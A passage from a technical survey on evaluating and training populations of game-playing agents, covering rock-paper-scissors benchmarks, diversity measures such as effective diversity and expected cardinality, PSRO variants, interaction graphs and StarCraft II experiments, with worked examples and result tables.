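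The bots are still varied enough to expose an agent that has only learned to play against particular opponents. A learner that trained against all 43 bots averaged 220 points per 1,000-round match against them. When it trained against 33 of them and then played the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130 points over 50 different splits. Its score against familiar opponents therefore overstated its general ability by more than 90 points.

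*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to test programs that a language model writes. The method prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro for a program that beats the current mixture of earlier programs, adds it to the collection, recomputes the equilibrium mixture and repeats these steps 20 times. The table compares two versions of this method with other agents.

| Agent | Average score | Worst loss to any bot | Average minus worst loss |
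|---|---|---|---|
| Learner trained on the 43 bots and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, predicting the next throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting the next throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Gemini's programs, written with sight of opponents' code and then revised | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Gemini's programs, written without information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
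| Neural networks trained by the same loop | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

None of these agents matches Greenberg, whose average minus worst loss is 284.5. The learner in the top row had an advantage because it trained against the same opponents used to evaluate it.

The programs that Gemini wrote without information on opponents show why the benchmark needs a worst-case score as well as an average. Their average is respectable, well above the 50.5 of another version of the method that lost only 25.2 to its worst opponent, but they lose 614 points in 1,000 rounds to at least one bot in the pool. A pool without such bots would have given them a good average without revealing this weakness.

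Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark depends on having bots that can exploit players' various mistakes. Even with this variety, in a game with only three moves, the pool reveals only about three quarters of what trained opponents can win.

### Two rosters, two rankings

*Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, a 2026 preprint by Deng, Xu and colleagues at Waseda University, examines how much a ranking changes with the pool of opponents. Its 54 agents, which represent 18 methods from fixed rules to neural networks, also play repeated rock-paper-scissors, in matches of 500 rounds. The tournament was run with ten random seeds. Each agent's score is its total over all matches, so it measures average rather than worst-case performance.

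The ranking of the 18 methods in this tournament had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their ranking in a smaller one of 19 agents. The top method also differed. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, took the first three places among the 54 agents. In the smaller tournament, an actor-critic learner (which trains one component to choose moves and another to judge them) came first with 3,985 points, and the recurrent network came second with 933.

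The two rosters contain nearly the same mix of methods. The larger has three versions of each, and the smaller has one of each plus a second recurrent network. But versions of the same method can score very differently. The three recurrent networks in the larger tournament scored 10,618, 7,071 and 6,177. The correlation of 0.65 therefore probably reflects which versions took part as well as which opponents they faced, so it is weak evidence about the effect of variety.

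A nine-agent roster changes the opponents more clearly, because it leaves out two kinds of agent that lose heavily to almost everyone. In the large tournament, the three worst agents each lost between 17,000 and 20,000 points, which went to the other players because the game is zero-sum. The recurrent network still came first without these easy wins. The rank correlation between the two tournaments was 0.52 over the eight methods they shared, but eight methods are too few to distinguish this reliably from zero.

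The preprint also reports 177 cycles of three methods among the 816 possible trios of 18 methods in the 19-agent roster. Deng and colleagues count any positive margin as a win. Deciding every pairing by coin toss would produce about 204 cycles, so the number alone is not evidence of a cyclic game. The sizes of the margins are better evidence. Every method beats the next by at least 37 points in the strongest cycle and by at least 16 in the tenth strongest, whereas chance alone would produce a margin of about 6 points between two random players over ten matches. Some of the cycles are therefore probably real, and many of the rest may be noise.

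### What the pool has to contain

Garnelo and colleagues' argument holds only if the pool contains a near-best response to each player under test. A varied pool is more likely to contain one, but it may not. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes RPS-X, a game that adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. This strategy wins 2/5 per game against the population of rock, paper and scissors. A pool of those three has as much variety as the ordinary game allows. Tested against that pool, the even mixture of the three has a worst case of 0 and appears unexploitable, but its true worst case in RPS-X is −2/5.

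A weaker opponent can expose a player's weaknesses better than a stronger one. Hennes and colleagues report the results of four sizes of Gemma 3 against each of the 43 bots. The two smallest models lost most heavily to Phasenbott, the next to Halbot and the largest to Predbot. Predbot, which predicts throws from how often the opponent has used each one, is not among the benchmark's ten best bots. It took 67 points per match from the largest model, while Greenberg, the best bot in the pool, took only 29. Testing the largest model against only the two competition winners, Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, would have shown a worst loss of 36 points per match.

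Even a very weak player can be useful for evaluating others. Antiflatbot was designed to beat one other house bot, Flatbot3, which tries to use all three throws equally often. The largest Gemma model beat Antiflatbot by 991 points out of 1,000, so a tester choosing opponents by strength would drop Antiflatbot. Flatbot3 would then no longer face the opponent that does best against it.

An equilibrium player, by contrast, is poor at exposing weaknesses, because even badly flawed players can tie with it. Hennes and colleagues also tested their programs at Leduc hold'em against three opponents: a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. All the agents had their worst result against the near-equilibrium player, and the best version of the method lost only 4.4 per match of 100 hands. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it is weak evidence, because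 the near-equilibrium player does not adapt to its opponent's mistakes and the other two are not trying to win.

Work on cooperative games has turned the idea of coverage into a procedure for choosing evaluators. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) is a toolkit for testing whether an agent can work with partners it has never met, for example in a shared kitchen in the video game Overcooked. It selects partners whose best responses differ from one another, because partners who behave differently may still call for similar responses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best response both to a player who always throws rock and to one who throws rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, so testing against both mostly measures one skill twice. ZSC-Eval finds that selecting partners by their best responses produces a more varied set than selecting them by their own behaviour.

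*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this procedure to choose 12 partners per kitchen layout from 24 or 60 candidates. The researchers pair each candidate with an agent trained as its best response and count how often each kind of event occurs for the best-response agent. These counts form a vector for the candidate. The researchers then pick the 12 candidates whose vectors point in the most different directions, as measured by the determinant of their similarity matrix, which is zero if two vectors point the same way and grows as they spread apart.

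The procedure only partly matches the argument about evaluators. It selects opponents or partners that require different responses from the player under test, which makes an average score more balanced. A worst-case score instead requires an opponent that is the best response to the player. Also, if none of the 60 candidates exposes a certain weakness, no selection of 12 will, and the tester has to train a new opponent to find it.

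## How can the strategic diversity of a population be measured?

Counting the players in a pool does not show how varied it is, because some may be copies or near-copies of others. Researchers have proposed several other scores, most of them calculated from the payoff table. These scores often rank two populations differently, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple enough game to show why.

### Effective diversity

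In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues define the effective diversity of a population as

d = sum over all pairs i, j of p_i × p_j × max(A_ij, 0)

Here A_ij is the average result of player i against player j, and p_i is the probability of player i in a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. The formula sets losses to zero because they would otherwise cancel the wins, so the score equals half the average size of a result when both sides draw their players from the equilibrium.

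In rock-paper-scissors, each throw has an equilibrium probability of 1/3 and the table contains three wins, so d = 3 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 1) = 1/3. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. Paper ties with itself, so d = 0. With a second copy of rock, the two rocks have a probability of 1/3 between them, and d stays at 1/3 however they split it. (For ratings, the corresponding property is clone invariance.)

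The value of d also depends on the size of the wins. If each throw won only 75% of the time against the throw it normally beats, for an average result of +0.5, d would fall to 1/6. Relative population performance does not reflect this difference, because a player with either set of throws can tie by mixing them evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the set with larger wins still does better against an opponent who always throws rock.

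Adding copies of a player does not change d, but adding other redundant players can. Suppose a fourth player joins who always uses the even mixture of the other three. Its payoffs are the average of the three rows already in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that such a player does not change the gamescape, the set of all payoff rows that a population can produce by mixing its players. But the new table has many equilibria, because the fourth player can take any share of the probability. Balduzzi and colleagues use the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, which here gives each player 1/4. Each of the three wins then contributes 1/16, so d drops to 3/16 even though the gamescape is the same.

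Effective diversity also ignores every player that the equilibrium leaves out. In RPS-X, the fourth strategy beats rock, paper and scissors, so the equilibrium consists of that strategy alone. Adding it to the other three makes the population unbeatable but lowers d from 1/3 to 0. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* objects that weaker players may be good at particular tasks and may lead to stronger players later in training. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that training for this score can fill a population with specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent.

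### Expected cardinality

The same paper on behavioural diversity proposes a score, expected cardinality, that takes every player into account. It uses a determinantal point process, which draws a random group of players from the population so that players with similar results rarely appear together. The score is the average size of this group.

The calculation first measures how similar each pair of players is by multiplying their payoffs against each opponent and adding up the products. If M is the payoff table, the table of similarities is L = M Mᵀ. In rock-paper-scissors, each throw has a similarity of 2 with itself and −1 with each of the others. The chance of drawing a group is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers its members. The determinant is large when the members' payoff rows are long and point in different directions, and zero when one row is a weighted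 sum of the others.

| Group | Number of such groups | Determinant of each | Chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| One throw | 3 | 2 | 6/16 |
| Two throws | 3 | 3 | 9/16 |
| All three throws | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average size is 1 × 6/16 + 2 × 9/16 = 1.5. Adding up λ/(1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L gives the same average without listing the groups. The eigenvalues here are 0, 3 and 3, so the sum is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. A population of only rock and paper scores 1.0.

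Adding a second rock, as both a player and an opponent, changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the score rises to 5/6 + 5/6 = 1.67. The process treats the two rocks as copies and never puts them in the same group. The score still rises because results against rock now count twice, which increases the vector length of the payoff rows for paper and scissors. If the copy joins only as a player, and the opponents remain one each of rock, paper and scissors, the score is 1.58. Ten rocks, one paper and one scissors score 1.91 when all of them also serve as opponents. The score can never exceed 2, which is the rank of the table, meaning the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. The measure is well defined when a population contains copies, which the paper presents as an advantage, but copies still inflate the score.

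Expected cardinality measures diversity better than rank when players are nearly the same. For example, a player who throws rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% beats one who throws rock 98% and scissors 2% by 0.01 on average. That small advantage is enough to give their payoff table rank 2, the same as for rock and paper, but its expected cardinality is only 0.0002.

A more serious fault is that expected cardinality does not distinguish a cycle of rival styles from a population whose players differ only in skill. Suppose a champion always beats a runner-up and a novice, and the runner-up always beats the novice. Every group of these players has the same determinant as a group of the same size in rock-paper-scissors, so this population also scores 1.5, although its effective diversity is 0.

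The score also depends on the units of the payoff table. If the table records the chance of winning minus one half, so that a certain win counts as +0.5, rock-paper-scissors scores 0.86 instead of 1.5. Scaling every row to length 1 removes this dependence, and rock-paper-scissors then scores 1.2 in either case.

### What players do and how they fare

Effective diversity and expected cardinality both depend only on results. Liu and colleagues call this response diversity and distinguish it from behavioural diversity, which concerns the moves players make. Players who behave very differently can get the same results. For example, against a pool that always throws rock, a player who always throws rock and one who chooses evenly at random among rock, paper and scissors both average 0. A small difference in behaviour can also change the result, as in a maze, where one different turn can decide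 whether a player gets out.

Liu and colleagues measure a new player's response diversity as the squared distance from its row of payoffs to the nearest row in the existing population's gamescape, which is the set of payoff rows the population can produce by mixing its players. If the population is rock and paper and the opponents are rock, paper and scissors, then scissors scores 4.5. A player who throws rock half the time and paper half the time scores 0, because the population can already produce the same payoffs by mixing.

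One way to measure behavioural diversity is to record how often a player reaches each position and which action it takes there, then compare this with the same record for the population's current equilibrium mixture. In a one-round game, this means comparing two sets of action probabilities. One standard method adds up the absolute differences and halves the total, which gives 1 for rock against paper and 2/3 for rock against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

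In large games it is impractical to record every position and action that the current mixture produces, so Liu and colleagues use two neural networks to estimate how unfamiliar a new player's behavior is. One network is random and fixed, and they train the other to copy its outputs on positions and actions from the mixture. If the copy is inaccurate on the new player's positions and actions, that player is probably doing something new, and the training method rewards it.

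Both measures have flaws. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that the behavioural score compares a new player with the current mixture rather than with each member of the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a second copy of rock therefore scores 2/3 against the even mixture, although the population already has a rock. Behavioural scores may also reward differences that never affect a result.

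A measure of response diversity can reward a player for losing. Suppose the population contains only paper and the only opponent is rock. Paper already wins every game, so a new player can only get a different result by doing worse, and scissors, which loses every game, gets the highest diversity score. Yao and colleagues raise this objection. Liu and colleagues had already met the problem in training, and solved it by first training each new player for its results and behavioural novelty, and only then adding the response bonus.

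They tested the bonuses on a game of hills on a plane, like those of Garnelo and colleagues. They built on PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which repeatedly adds a player trained to beat a mixture of the current players. The highest possible population effectivity in this game is 0. Against the strongest opponents in the test, ordinary PSRO reached −0.546 and a version that trains several players in parallel reached −0.125. Adding both diversity bonuses to the parallel version raised this only to −0.122, so most of the improvement came from parallel training.

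The behavioural bonus on its own left population effectivity about the same as without it, at −0.126, but tripled the exploitability of the final mixture from 0.13 to 0.41. The population contained a good mixture, but the equilibrium of its payoff table was a worse one. Liu and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how this can happen. If one side has all three throws and the other has only rock, the equilibrium of their table has the first side always playing paper, which loses every time to scissors, although that side could have played the even mixture.

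### Population exploitability and the policy hull

Yao and colleagues measure a population without depending on a particular pool of opponents. They define its policy hull as the set of all mixtures of its strategies, and its population exploitability as the lowest exploitability of any mixture in the hull, averaged over the two sides of the game. This is the same idea as population effectivity with the sign reversed. In rock-paper-scissors, population exploitability is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three throws.

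Population exploitability is useful for tracking progress. It is 0 exactly when the population's hull contains an equilibrium of the whole game. If one population's hull contains another's, the first population's exploitability is never higher than the second's. Adding a player to a population therefore cannot raise its population exploitability, though it can raise the exploitability of the mixture that PSRO selects.

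Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. The result challenges a whole group of training methods, which used effective diversity, expected cardinality or response diversity to enlarge the gamescape. The argument can be checked on a population that contains only rock, by comparing the effect of adding paper with the effect of adding a player who plays all three throws with equal probability. The response score is measured against rock, paper and scissors.

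| Score | Add paper | Add the even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cardinality of the pair | 1.0 | 0 |
| Response diversity of the new player | 6 | 2 |
| Behavioural diversity of the new player | 1 | 2/3 |
| Population exploitability of the pair | 1/3 | 0 |

None of the diversity scores favours the even mixture, and three of them favour paper. Yet only the even mixture makes the population unexploitable.

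Yao and colleagues instead reward a new player for its distance from the policy hull. They describe each player by the probabilities of its own choices along every path through the game. This description does not depend on the opponents, and it always differs between two players who would behave differently. Enlarging the hull can never raise population exploitability, so this bonus is better justified than those based on the gamescape.

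However, the theorem ensures only that additions do no harm, not that the most distant addition is the best. In this example, rewarding distance would also favour paper, which is further from rock than the even mixture is, by the same measure as in the table. Both additions enlarge the hull, but neither enlarged hull contains the other, and the theorem does not compare them.

Population exploitability also doesn't measure variety. A population whose only member uses the even mixture gets the best possible score, 0, although it cannot expose any other player's weaknesses. A trainer who wants a strong mixture and an evaluator who wants to expose weaknesses should therefore use different scores to choose populations. Population exploitability also takes a lot of computation, because it requires searching the whole game for best responses. For StarCraft II, Garnelo and colleagues instead used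 proxies based on the game's units.

### Coverage of a map

Quality-diversity search methods look for many different good solutions instead of one best solution. To measure variety, researchers divide the space of possible players into a map of cells and keep the best player found in each. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a player. The QD-score is the average quality over all cells, with empty cells counting as zero.

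A simple map for rock-paper-scissors has three cells, one for each throw, and places each player in the cell for their most frequent throw. Rock, paper and scissors together cover the whole map, while rock and paper cover two thirds. If quality is the average score against the three throws, with a tie counting half, every throw has a quality of 0.5. The QD-score is then 0.5 for the full set and 0.33 for rock and paper. Adding a second rock changes neither score because each cell keeps only one player.

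*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) used such a map to compare methods that have a language model write game-playing programs. In one game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer that cannot turn sharply chases a slower evader that can. Each method produced 250 programs for each side.

- The plain method repeatedly improved one program per side, using the results of their matches.
- Novelty search kept programs that differed from earlier ones, regardless of their performance.
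- Quality-diversity search also kept new kinds of program, and replaced an existing program when a similar one performed better.
- A control method asked for new programs without showing the model any results.

A text-embedding model turned each program's code into 64 numbers, which a standard statistical method reduced to two. The resulting plane was divided into 625 cells to make the map. A program's quality was its average win rate against a shared pool of human-written programs, the three best from each experiment and a random selection of others.

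The two methods that searched for novelty covered significantly more of the map than the two that did not. But novelty search produced weak evaders, while the plain method, with lower coverage, produced the evader with the highest Elo rating in a tournament of champions. Dharna and colleagues note that QD-scores and Elo ratings need not be correlated, since a QD-score assesses a whole search method and an Elo rating assesses one program.

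Quality-diversity search had the highest average QD-score, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders. With three runs per method, the differences between the champions may also be due to chance. Even so, the disagreement clearly arises because a champion's rating does not depend on the rest of the map, so filling another cell with a poor program does not raise it.

Coverage depends on the choice of map as much as on the players. Here the cells reflect the text of the programs, so two programs that always make the same moves could fall in different cells if their code looked different. The axes also come from the particular programs in each study, so coverage figures from two studies can't be compared. A finer grid would put the 99% and 98% rock players in separate cells and count them as two styles.

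### Does adding varied players bring a population closer to equilibrium?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, compared Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus with a method that directly targets population exploitability. They start from a weakness in the many versions of PSRO that choose the mixture to train against using only the payoffs among the current players. They prove that for any such rule, there are games in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy in the game.

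In each round, Global PSRO forms several mixtures of the current players, one by a standard rule and the rest at random. It trains a response to each mixture, using a single neural network for all the responses to save computation. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each response, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opponent it trained to exploit the enlarged population.

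The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Each method was allowed 153.6 million steps of play. Zhang and colleagues ran PSRO with and without the diversity bonus under four rules for choosing the mixture: the Nash equilibrium, equal weights, a ranking method called AlphaRank, and replicator dynamics, a model of evolution. The table shows estimated population exploitability, where lower is better.

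| Method | Half the budget, no bonus | Half the budget, with bonus | Full budget, no bonus | Full budget, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| PSRO, replicator dynamics | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Global PSRO | 0.056 | not listed | 0.046 | not listed |

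Adding varied players worked less well than choosing players by their effect on the population. With the full budget, the best version with a diversity bonus had more than three times the population exploitability of Global PSRO. Sharing one network does not explain the gap, because NeuPL also shares one and ended with an exploitability between 0.132 and 0.334.

The diversity bonus had lowered population exploitability under three of the four rules by the end, although it had not helped under any of them by the halfway point. The improvement was clear for replicator dynamics and equal weights, but the differences for AlphaRank and the Nash equilibrium were smaller than the variation between runs. Early harm and later benefit make sense if a varied player is often a poor response to the current mixture but keeps the loop from repeating itself.

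Zhang and colleagues also added a diversity bonus to the training of candidates in Global PSRO. The bonus improved the method overall, most in Leduc hold'em, with smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. Diversity seems to help most when it widens the pool of candidates and a different criterion is used to choose among them. In tests on smaller games, picking a candidate at random was one of the changes that hurt Global PSRO most.

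The comparison covers only one diversity method, and its Goofspiel figures are estimates because an exact calculation would take too much computation. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with the Nash equilibrium did slightly better than Global PSRO. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because the game is so small that a few players already represent almost all of it.

### Populations that share one behaviour

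Outside zero-sum games, a population can do well by every usual standard and have no variety. *The Clone Game* (2026) shows that the members of a population can all behave identically while having zero regret (no player would have gained by sticking to the best single choice in hindsight), no incentive to switch and the highest possible total payoff. For example, when the two concert-goers both choose Bach, they are in equilibrium and their combined payoff of 5 is the highest possible.

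The paper studies AI agents that share prompts, objectives or training recipes. If they all behave the same way, an attack that works on one works on all. The paper measures this risk by strategic collision, the expected rate at which an attack on one behaviour carries over to other agents. It also proposes a learning rule with a bonus for rare behaviour. On six small games, this rule lowered collision from 0.569 to 0.430 and the success rate of attacks from 0.613 to 0.472, compared with Hedge, a standard learning rule, while keeping 94% of Hedge's total payoff. These figures assume that each attack targets one specific behaviour, so they would not apply to an attack that works on agents with different behaviours.

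### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it needs | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | Payoff table and its equilibrium | Decisive wins among equilibrium players | Every player outside the equilibrium |
| Expected cardinality | Payoff table in fixed units | Players with dissimilar results | The difference between a cycle and a ladder; copies can raise it |
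| Response diversity | Results against a chosen pool | Results that no mixture of current players can produce | Differences that the pool does not expose; whether the new results are any good |
| Behavioural diversity | Records of positions and actions | Moves that the current mixture rarely makes | Whether the moves affect results; copies of existing players |
| Distance from the policy hull | Each player's choice probabilities | Strategies that no mixture of current players can reproduce | Which of two new strategies lowers exploitability more |
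| Population exploitability | Best responses from the whole game | A mixture that is hard to beat | Variety itself |
| Map coverage | A rule that assigns players to cells | Players in many cells | Strength, and differences within a cell |
| QD-score | A map and a shared pool of opponents | Good players in many cells | The strength of the single best player |
| Strategic collision (lower is better) | How often agents share a behaviour | Agents that do not share a weakness | How well the agents play |

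## How does the choice of training opponents change a population?

Programmers wrote the 43 bots of the rock-paper-scissors benchmark by hand, but nobody can write hundreds of strong StarCraft II players in different styles, so researchers who want varied evaluators train them. How a player learns to play depends on its training opponents, so the choice of those opponents helps determine which weaknesses the finished population can expose in others.

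Garnelo and colleagues trained 15 agents on their three-hill version of rock-paper-scissors. The agents moved across the plane together when each trained against all the others, but independently when each trained only against itself.

### Interaction graphs

An interaction graph shows which agents learn from which. Each node is an agent, and the weight on an arrow from agent w to agent v sets how much of v's training comes from games against w. There need not be an arrow back from v to w, so v may learn to beat w while w learns from another agent. The weights stay constant during training in a fixed graph and change with game results in an adaptive one.

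Familiar training methods correspond to particular graphs. In self-play, each agent learns only from a past version of itself. In all-to-all training, each learns from every agent, including itself. In PSRO, the agents are numbered and each learns from those with lower numbers.

In the small-game experiments of Garnelo and colleagues, the training program picks a learner at random, picks an opponent with probability proportional to the weights on the learner's incoming arrows, and updates only the learner from their game. All the agents keep learning, so each agent's opponents keep changing, whereas in standard PSRO each new agent trains against agents that have stopped learning.

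### When the choice of opponent matters

In some games the choice of opponent hardly matters. Garnelo and colleagues call a game monotone if results depend only on a difference in skill, as the Elo formula assumes:

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w))

Here f is a player's skill and σ is an increasing function. The gradient of a result is the direction in which a small change to the learner's parameters improves that result fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient of v's result against w is

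σ′(f(v) − f(w)) × ∇f(v)

where σ′ is the slope of σ and ∇f(v) is the direction that raises v's skill fastest. The opponent appears only in the slope, which is a positive number, so the gradients against any two opponents w and u point the same way. Their inner product, which is negative when two directions conflict, is

σ′(f(v) − f(w)) × σ′(f(v) − f(u)) × |∇f(v)|²

This is never negative, which is Proposition 1 of the paper. It is zero only when ∇f(v) is zero, meaning that no small change improves the learner's skill. (The paper calls this a local maximum of f, though any flat point of f would do.)

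A small step that improves play against one opponent in a monotone game therefore improves play against all of them, but the strength of the training signal still depends on the opponent. On the Elo scale, the slope of the win probability is steepest between equally rated players. It falls to a third of that value against an opponent 400 points away and to about 4% against one 800 points away, so a learner gains little from games it almost always wins or loses.

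Rock-paper-scissors breaks the rule. Let a learner throw rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s.

| Opponent | Learner's average result | Direction of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | p − s | More paper, less scissors |
| Always paper | s − r | More scissors, less rock |
| Always scissors | r − p | More rock, less paper |

Training against rock, paper and scissors pushes a learner in the directions (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), with coordinates in the same order. Any two of these vectors have an inner product of −1. All three sum to zero, so a learner that meets the three opponents equally often gets no push, even if it always throws rock and is therefore as exploitable as possible.

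Training opponents can also push a player in opposite directions when a game has no cycles. In the disc games of Bertrand and colleagues, each player has a strength and a number b that scales its margins, and there are no cycles when every b is positive. A player that raises its own b wins by more against weaker opponents and loses by more against stronger ones, so training against weaker opponents pushes b up and training against stronger ones pushes it down.

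### Adding one player at a time

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO starts with a random player. In each round, a rule turns the payoff table of the current population into a mixture of its players, and reinforcement learning trains a new member to beat that mixture. The paper shows that several older methods differ only in the mixture they train against.

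| Mixture that the new player trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The latest finished player only | Iterated best response |
| The opponent that is still learning | Independent learning |
| All finished players equally | Fictitious play |
| A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Starting from rock, iterated best response adds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never stops. Fictitious play adds paper twice before it adds scissors, because paper still does best against an equal mixture of rock and paper. Double oracle adds paper, then scissors, then stops, because nothing beats an equal mixture of all three.

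Training against an equilibrium has drawbacks too. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) warn that a player trained this way may play badly in situations that the equilibrium players never bring about. As a compromise, they give every member of the population a minimum probability in the mixture of training opponents. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) adds that the guarantees for equilibrium-based PSRO do not hold outside two-player zero-sum games.

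The loop also takes a lot of computation, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill in the payoff table as the main source. The 2017 paper had already proposed a parallel version that keeps no table. It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against recent copies of the levels below. This version is the closest to the PSRO interaction graph. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the original loop but computes exact best responses, so that training noise does not affect the comparison between rules for choosing the mixture.

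In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a population can stop growing too early. Suppose its rock, paper and scissors players each win only 75% of the games they should win. Their even mixture is already unbeatable, so a new player can't gain anything by training against it, and the three never become more decisive. As an alternative, they propose rectified Nash, which trains each equilibrium player only against the equilibrium players it beats or ties. Rock then trains against scissors and becomes a purer rock. Training rock against paper, which beats it, would push it towards scissors, and doing the same for all three would make the players more alike.

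Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on two resource-allocation games, one of them Colonel Blotto with three areas and ten coins, giving each method the same number of training runs. Rectified Nash produced the strongest populations. Self-play did worst, partly because it outputs one agent while the others output a population. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, the resulting population slightly outperformed both equilibrium-based PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto, but it still did worst in the other game.

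### Nine graphs on small games

Garnelo and colleagues used nine graphs to train their four-agent populations on the two continuous versions of rock-paper-scissors and on Blotto. The first five graphs in the table are fixed, while the last four start fully connected and then change according to the results.

| Graph | Whom each agent trains against | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | Everyone, including itself | Sharing as much experience as possible |
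| Self-play | A past version of itself | Keeping the agents independent |
| Cycle | One neighbour, with the arrows forming a loop | Copying the cyclic structure of the game |
| Hierarchical cycle | One neighbour in the loop, except for one agent that trains against everyone | Adding an agent that learns to beat all the specialists |
| PSRO | Agents with lower numbers | Building up levels of competence |
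| Play better | Agents it is losing to | Removing weaknesses |
| Play worse | Agents it is beating | Sharpening strengths |
| Play worse and self | Agents it is beating, and itself | Sharpening strengths while always having an opponent |
| Rectified Nash | Agents it is beating, if it is in the equilibrium; otherwise itself | Sharpening only the agents that matter in equilibrium |

Directed cycles produced specialists because each agent could concentrate on beating an opponent that was not training against it. These populations spread over all three hills and had higher effective diversity. Under symmetric graphs, the agents shared one objective and tended to converge on the same strategy, then chase each other from hill to hill.

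A population could stay varied even if its agents never settled. Under the cycle graph, agents kept moving between hills, but slowly and one at a time, so the population kept all three covered. Self-play populations covered about as many hills, although every agent kept circling. In contrast, some populations whose agents had all settled occupied a single hill.

A fixed graph helped when its shape matched the game. With four agents, the hierarchical cycle has three agents in a loop plus a fourth that trains against everyone, which suits a game with three hills. It did worse on Blotto, where the relationships between strategies are more complicated. The adaptive graphs did reasonably well on both games because their shape depends on the results.

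Training against stronger opponents made agents harder to exploit, and training against weaker ones made them better at exploiting others. A player who throws rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly becomes safer by training against an opponent that plays paper, because it learns to throw less rock. An agent trained against weaker opponents may perfect its play against opponents nobody will meet. These effects fit the argument of Balduzzi and colleagues that fixing weaknesses reduces variety. Training one robust agent requires a different interaction graph from training a varied set of evaluators.

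As with the evaluator pools, the evidence consists of plots, and the paper does not quantify the advantage of any graph. It also finds that more diverse populations performed better, but in these games a population gains just by having an agent on every hill.

### The StarCraft II test

StarCraft II is a harder test of the same ideas. Garnelo and colleagues trained populations of four agents for 3 billion learning steps, all playing Protoss (one of the game's three races) on one map, Kairos Junction. The agents had the same design as DeepMind's AlphaStar and also began by imitating human games, but they did not train against frozen past versions or specially trained exploiters.

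Effective diversity is hard to interpret in such a game, so the researchers used two substitutes based on the 19 kinds of Protoss unit. They recorded how often each agent built each unit over the last 700 million steps.

- Coverage is the share of the 19 units that the four agents built at least 5% of the time on average.
- Diversity compares every pair of agents. For each pair, it takes the unit whose building rates differ most and squares the difference. The population's score is the lowest result over all pairs.

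Performance is the best agent's average win rate against the hard-coded test agents. The paper gives results for five of the nine graphs.

| Graph | Performance | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 47% | 89% (17 units) | 39% |
| Hierarchical cycle | 46% | 74% (14 units) | 29% |
| Cycle | 30% | 74% (14 units) | 12% |
| Rectified Nash | 43% | 63% (12 units) | 3% |
| Self-play | 44% | 53% (10 units) | 0% |

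A diversity of 39% means even the two most similar all-to-all agents differed by 62 percentage points in how often they built some unit. A diversity of 0% means at least two of the self-play agents built each unit at nearly the same rate.

Several findings from the small games did not hold in StarCraft II. All-to-all training, which had made agents collapse onto one strategy, produced the most varied population and the best agent. The plain cycle, which had kept all three hills covered, produced by far the weakest agent. Each agent in a loop of four learns from a single opponent, which can be enough in rock-paper-scissors but leaves a StarCraft II agent unprepared for most opponents it may meet. Under rectified Nash, if one agent comes to dominate, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone and all the others go back to self-play. Garnelo and colleagues report that the population collapsed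 in this way and could not recover.

Variety also did not reliably make populations stronger. The two most varied populations performed best, but the self-play population, with no measured diversity, came within three points of the top and beat the more varied cycle population by 14. The table gives one figure per graph and no spread between runs, so only the cycle population's weakness is clear.

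The performance measure scores only the best agent, by its average result, so another member that wins where the best one loses does not raise the population's score. The result therefore bears on whether varied companions produce a strong individual, but offers little evidence on whether varied populations are better at exposing weaknesses, which is what an evaluator needs. The diversity score is also flawed, because one pair of nearly identical agents brings it to zero however different the other two agents are.

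### AlphaStar's league

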